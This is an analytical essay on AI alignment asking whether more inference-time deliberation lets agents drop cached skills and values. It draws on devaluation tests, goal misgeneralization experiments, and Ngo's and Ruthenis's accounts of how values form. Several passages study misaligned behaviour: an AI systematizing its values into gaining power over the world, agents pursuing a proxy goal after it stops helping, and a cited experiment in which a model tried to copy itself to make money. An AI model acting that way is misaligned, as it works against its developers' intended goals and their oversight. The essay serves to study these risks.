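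A lower price for the same score doesn't show whether a system is caching less. Better hardware makes both learned responses and deliberation cheaper. By the break-even rule, this weakens the case for caching mainly where stored answers may be wrong. If the price falls because better training lets a model solve the task with fewer tokens, the saving comes from caching.

Researchers can separate the effects of learning and deliberation by limiting how much a model may deliberate. AISI's cybersecurity tests allowed each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and the time horizon still doubled every 4.7 months. Larger token budgets can't explain that growth because the limit stayed the same, although the newer models may have used more of their budget or more computation per token. A large part of the improvement probably came from what the models had learned, including how to use a chain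 of thought and tools well, rather than from more deliberation.

Help Net Security reports that AISI believes that without the token limit, success rates would have been too high to calculate a time horizon. Inference compute and training evidently both contributed, and the benefit of each may depend on the other. Even with unlimited tokens, a weak model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, because it is less likely than a stronger model to notice that an approach has failed and try something else.

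ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest the same. The model did better and cost less when it kept its earlier reasoning, although it was reusing results from the same game, not from training.

### The amount cached and its share of the work

AI systems almost certainly cache more than they used to. Models can now do longer tasks without a chain of thought, and although some of that ability is calculation, models also learn their methods of calculation in training. It is harder to determine what share of the work relies on learned responses, because that depends on the tasks considered.

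On a fixed set of tasks, newer models tend to rely more on learned responses. GPT-5.5 could solve 39% of a set of competition maths problems immediately, and Astra could solve 77%, which left fewer problems where a chain of thought could make a difference. On the hardest tasks that models can do at all, reliance on learned responses has probably been falling, at least until Astra, because the time horizon with a chain of thought has grown faster than the one without. Learning to read is similar. A child sounds out words that an adult recognises at once, but the adult may spend an hour thinking about a contract that the child could not have attempted.

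How much a model relies on learned responses also depends on how reliance is measured. One measure is how much of the solution the model had at the start. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem had very little of it, so by this measure it relied mostly on deliberation. Another measure is how many times the model used something it had learned. Each token came from a forward pass through weights set by training, so by this measure the long answer relies on training more than a one-word answer does.

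The working-memory view would have stronger support if models with more inference compute could do without good learned responses. A poorly trained model should then catch up with a well-trained one when both have enough compute. Jones's results suggest that this can happen in Hex on a small board, where more search makes up for less training, though each further cut in training requires a larger increase in search. The evidence for language models is weaker, but the four-in-a-row study gives a reason to doubt that they can do without good learned responses, since most of the useful extra computation went into applying the same learned judgement to more moves.

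## Whether the argument carries over from skills to values

A chess player who keeps losing with a favourite move has a reason to drop it, because the move was only a way to win. A terminal value is held for its own sake, so there is no further goal it could fail to serve. So even if more inference compute made AI systems less dependent on stored skills, they might still keep stored values.

### An action, an estimate or an end

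Suppose a developer trains an agent in a simulated valley, where it earns 10 points for every bridge it builds. Each bridge uses five logs, and logs are scarce, so the agent spends most of its time gathering them. After training, the river dries up and bridges no longer earn points, so logs have no use.

The agent's next action depends on what it has stored. It may have stored an action, such as picking up any log it sees. It may have stored an estimate that a log is worth 2 points, a fifth of a bridge's value. Or it may have come to want logs for their own sake.

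| What the agent has stored | A log lies in its path | A fallen tree blocks the usual route to the logs | It has worked out that logs are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | Picks it up | Doesn't look for another route | Stops, if it thinks before acting |
| An estimate of usefulness | Picks it up | Finds another route | Stops |
| A terminal value | Picks it up | Finds another route | Continues |

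Experience can also correct a stored estimate. If the agent lowers its estimate by a tenth each time a log turns out to be useless, the estimate falls below a tenth of its original value after 22 useless logs. An agent that wants logs for their own sake gets what it wants from every log, so it never gets a disappointing result to learn from.

Training may not reveal which of these the agent has stored. Suppose that it tries to maximise

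10 × bridges + w × logs in hand,

where w is how much it values a log as an end. Building a bridge brings it 10 units and costs it 5w, so it will build as long as w is below 2. With a w of 3 it would hoard its logs, earn nothing, and training would correct it. But while every log is needed for a bridge, an agent with a w of 1 behaves much like one with a w of zero and earns the same reward. The difference appears only when the river dries up.

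### Outcome devaluation as a test

Psychologists call their experiments with rats and spoiled food *outcome devaluation*. The experimenters withhold food during the test and take two other precautions worth copying. They change the food's value without changing the connection between the lever and the food, and they compare the rat with others whose food is still good, since a tired rat would also press less.

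In the valley, the developer would let the agent learn separately that bridges no longer earn points, then watch whether it still gathers logs. If it stops, it was connecting logs to bridges. If it continues, it may have stored any of the three things in the table. The developer then needs further tests, such as blocking the usual route or prompting the agent to work out what the logs are for.

Even an animal that plans can choose badly if its estimate of a reward's value is out of date. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry went on working for food when they were full, unless they had eaten that food while full before. They apparently had to learn that the food was worth less to them in that state. An AI agent that fails a devaluation test might likewise be planning properly with an outdated estimate.

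In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment close to a devaluation test. Their agent earned rewards in a maze by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were more keys than chests, and the agent still tended to collect keys it could never use. This is good evidence that training can leave an agent pursuing a means after it stops helping. But the agent may only have learned to move towards keys, which would be a stored action. Calling the keys a terminal value would require evidence that the agent understood the extra ones were useless.

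### Keeping means and ends apart

In principle an agent never has to confuse the two. In the standard description of ideal choice,

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

where P stands for the agent's beliefs and U for its terminal values. Gathering logs has a high value as long as P connects logs with bridges, and loses it once P changes. U stays the same throughout. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* compares the two kinds of value to integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other automatically.

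People don't seem to neatly separate their values from the shortcuts they use to pursue them. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) uses the example of healthy eating. Most people can't calculate the nutrients in their meals, so they learn that spinach is healthy and potato chips are not, as if health were a substance inside the food. Some then insist on organic food even where it has no measurable benefit.

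The rule about healthy food is a cached answer, and the example suggests that people can come to endorse such a rule as a value, but it is only an illustration. Someone who insists on organic food may care about farm animals, or may wrongly believe that it is more nutritious. The second person has an outdated estimate and should lose interest once the evidence convinces them. Only someone who accepted the evidence, had no other reason and still insisted would have come to value organic food for its own sake.

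### Simpler values and forgotten reasons

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes another way for values to change, in which an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone with ordinary moral intuitions may come to care mainly about total welfare, then treat honesty as just one way to increase it. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematize them into the broader goal of gaining power over the world.

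Values can also become narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and then receives further training where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns as much reward there as wanting resources. If the narrower value is also simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear. Similarly, the agent in the valley might once have valued building materials in general and ended up valuing only logs.

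Neither process is caching, since the agent starts with something it already wants as an end. Systematization can even turn an end back into a means, as when someone who valued honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and begins to lie whenever lying is useful. So if more deliberation weakened stored values, it might weaken ones that developers wanted to keep.

Ngo uses caching to explain why broad values needn't make an agent slow. A utilitarian can't calculate the consequences of every act, but can, for example, work out once that keeping promises is generally useful and then keep them by default. This applies the amortization view to values, and the stored rule remains instrumental.

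He also draws a comparison similar to the argument from human limits. Brains are much more constrained in size and data than artificial neural networks, so advanced AI systems probably have less need for simple values and may be more conservative than people. But this comparison concerns limits on what a mind can learn and store, rather than on how much it can think about at once. Greater conservatism would also help preserve an unwanted value, such as a taste for logs, if training had already produced one.

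Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, objected in the discussion under Ngo's post that an agent has no reason to replace values it already holds. If it cares about X, Y and Z, a simpler W that usually produces them is useful for quick decisions. But the agent would look back from time to time to check that W still served the other three. In Ruthenis's account, an agent translates its values into whatever terms it is reasoning in:

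value of a broad situation = expected value of the detailed situations it makes likely.

Suppose an agent cares only about whether Alice and Bob have jobs, and values each job at 1 unit. If each of them has a 90% chance of a job in a growing economy and a 70% chance in a shrinking one, growth is worth 1.8 − 1.4, or 0.4 units. The agent can store this number and promote growth without thinking about Alice and Bob each time. If they both move to a country that the local economy doesn't affect, local growth becomes worthless to the agent.

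Ruthenis thinks people forget that growth was only a means, though an ideal agent never would. The more people reason in broad terms, the more they drift towards valuing the broad goal itself. When Ngo summarised this as a design flaw in the human brain, Ruthenis called it a design choice instead, because people learn their values from scratch and never completely stop learning them.

Ngo accepted that forgetting is probably part of the explanation, but thought it mattered more that people have an incomplete picture of the world and that their values often fail to settle what they should do. Someone may think that it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, that it is wrong to push a person onto the tracks, and that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. To make these judgements consistent, the person has to change at least one. Ruthenis replied that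 people do choose when their rules conflict, so the rules must already have relative strengths.

The two moved closer to agreement during the exchange. Ngo agreed that an agent might cache an instrumental strategy and forget to update it, and that this could look like systematization even though it is a separate process. They still disagree mainly about how often agents prefer simplicity strongly enough to change what they care about.

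More deliberation has different effects in the two accounts. If the agent in the valley clearly remembers that it wanted bridges, extra thought can show it that the logs are useless and lead it back to bridges. If its original aim was to improve the valley, it might discover that it had never settled what counts as an improvement, and further thought could produce a new, simpler aim instead of recovering the old one. Neither writer offers experiments showing which happens more often, and Ngo himself calls the idea very speculative.

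Ngo has since questioned the distinction between means and ends. He suggests that people start with some early values and develop strategies to achieve them, and that these strategies then become fixed and give rise to further strategies. He compares this to evolution, in which old genes, such as those for chlorophyll, persist because newer genes have adapted to work with them and replacing them would break too much. On this account, an agent might keep an outdated value because replacing it would be too disruptive, even if the agent could easily look up the reason for it.

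Commenters objected, with good reason, that many people work for years at jobs that are useful to them but that they never come to love, and that people often love something the first time they try it. So being useful for a long time isn't enough to make something valued for its own sake, and some things are valued that way from the start.

### How habits could become values

Ruthenis had earlier proposed, in *Value Formation*, that an agent could turn stored actions into values by thinking about them. In this model, training first produces many separate habits that work well in particular situations. They can't cope with every situation, so training then adds a general ability to search for plans. Connecting this search directly to the reward would bypass the habits and lose the knowledge they contain. The search therefore begins by serving the habits, and the agent gradually works out what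 each of them is for.

The agent then combines the purposes it has found. If one habit controls x, another controls y, and together they keep z steady, the agent may conclude that it wants z. From then on it ignores x and y if they stop affecting z. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up enjoying expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he values status, and would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

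The agent in the valley might look at all its habits together and decide that it gathers logs in order to build bridges. But if it has dozens of habits for finding, carrying and guarding logs and only one for building, it might decide that it wants logs for their own sake. Ruthenis accepts that any habit could become a value, even one for folding blankets, though such a weak habit would have little influence.

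The order of people's experiences also affects what they conclude they like. Someone who spends years reading about spiders in a country with few of them may decide that they like spiders. If they then meet one and feel afraid, they may treat the fear as an exception. Someone with the same interests and fears who had met spiders from the start might have reached a less favourable conclusion.

If this model is right, more inference compute could lead an agent to adopt a new terminal value by mistake, but it could also help the agent undo the mistake. People form habits around a new value, and the habits it came from may fade. A model with fixed weights keeps its original habits however long it reasons, so it can go back to them and reach a better conclusion. This protection is weaker if developers later train the model on its own reasoning, because its mistaken conclusions may then change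 the weights. Ngo likewise expects that training could store a model's reasoning about its goals.

Ruthenis doesn't claim that correcting these mistakes would give the agent the aims its developers intended. The agent's habits were only an approximate guide to what training rewarded, so the values it derives from them would be approximate too. By 2023 he preferred the simpler explanation he gave Ngo, although he still found the earlier model plausible.

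### Fast proxies

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training under pressure for fast computation favours proxies, which are things an agent pursues in place of what the training rewards because the two usually go together. Their example comes from evolution, which favours reproduction. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect its chances of having descendants, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

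A calculation with invented numbers shows how this pressure depends on the budget. Suppose the agent chooses among plans by simulating them, and needs 50 steps to see how many bridges a plan will produce but only 5 to see how many logs. With a budget of 500 steps, it can compare 10 plans by bridges or 100 by logs. If the plans' results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 100 is 2.51 better. Choosing by logs gives an average gain in bridges of 2.51 × ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between logs and bridges, so logs are the better guide when ρ is above 1.54/2.51, or about 0.61.

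| Simulation steps available | Plans compared by bridges | Plans compared by logs | Logs are the better guide if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.84 |

More computation removes the advantage of a poor proxy but not of a very good one. In the valley, the correlation during training is close to 1 because almost every log goes into a bridge, so logs keep their advantage as a proxy at all three budgets. The break-even rule for caching gave the same result for answers that never go out of date.

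The timing of the extra computation also matters. The pressure that Hubinger and colleagues describe acts during training and affects which objective the agent acquires. Allowing more computation during training may produce an agent that pursues bridges. If the agent gets it only after training, it may already be pursuing logs and could use the computation to find more of them.

Hubinger and colleagues also noted that pressure for speed can make agents less likely to search for plans at all, since stored responses are faster. An agent under severe pressure might therefore have only stored responses and no internal objective that could be misdirected.

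### When more inference compute would dissolve a stored value

More deliberation sometimes helps people set aside stored actions, as it did when experimenters swapped the keys that people had practised pressing. But those people knew the new rule, wanted to get the answer right and had not come to care about the old keys. An AI agent would have to meet similar conditions before extra computation could let it set aside a stored value.

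An agent must still represent its original goal of building bridges to work out that logs have stopped helping with it. Learning only to recognise logs isn't enough. In training, the developer's software counted the bridges and awarded the points, so the agent could have done well without forming an idea of what the points were for. A language model might do better, because a written description of the task could remind it of the goal. But it would have to use the reminder, and the language models in the four-in-a-row study made little use of the deeper lines of play they had written down.

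The agent also needs a reason to recheck whether logs are still useful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they have stopped being useful since its last check, and that continuing to gather them would then waste 5 units of effort. A check that always detects the change saves at most 0.05 units on average. The agent won't make a check that takes 0.2 units, but it will if computation becomes ten times more efficient and the check takes only 0.02. The argument that more inference compute does away with stored values works well here, because the agent has stored an estimate that the check can correct.

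The argument fails if training has made the agent value logs for their own sake. Gathering them then wastes nothing by its own standards, so the agent gains nothing from the check, however easy the check is. The agent may even know that its developer rewarded it for building bridges and still value logs, just as people still like sugar after learning that a taste for it helped their ancestors survive.

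Some recent experiments test language models for instrumental goals, but the resulting behaviour can be hard to classify. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) reports cases in which a model asked to make money tried to copy itself. The model could have worked out on the spot that copies might help it make money, so the behaviour doesn't show that it valued copies as an end or had stored anything about them. The paper also compares models trained in different ways, which doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute. Langosco and colleagues' experiment with keys and chests doesn't isolate it either, because it varied the agent's surroundings rather than how long the agent could deliberate.

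To isolate the effect of reasoning time, researchers could take one trained agent, keep its weights fixed, make something it had learned to gather, such as logs, useless, and vary only how long it could reason. If it gathered fewer logs when it reasoned longer, it had probably stored an action or an estimate. If it correctly explained that the logs were useless but kept gathering them, a terminal value would be more likely, though the gathering could still be a habit that its reasoning failed to control. A capable agent might also keep logs in case somebody needed them later, so the researchers would have to make sure that it expected no later use for them.
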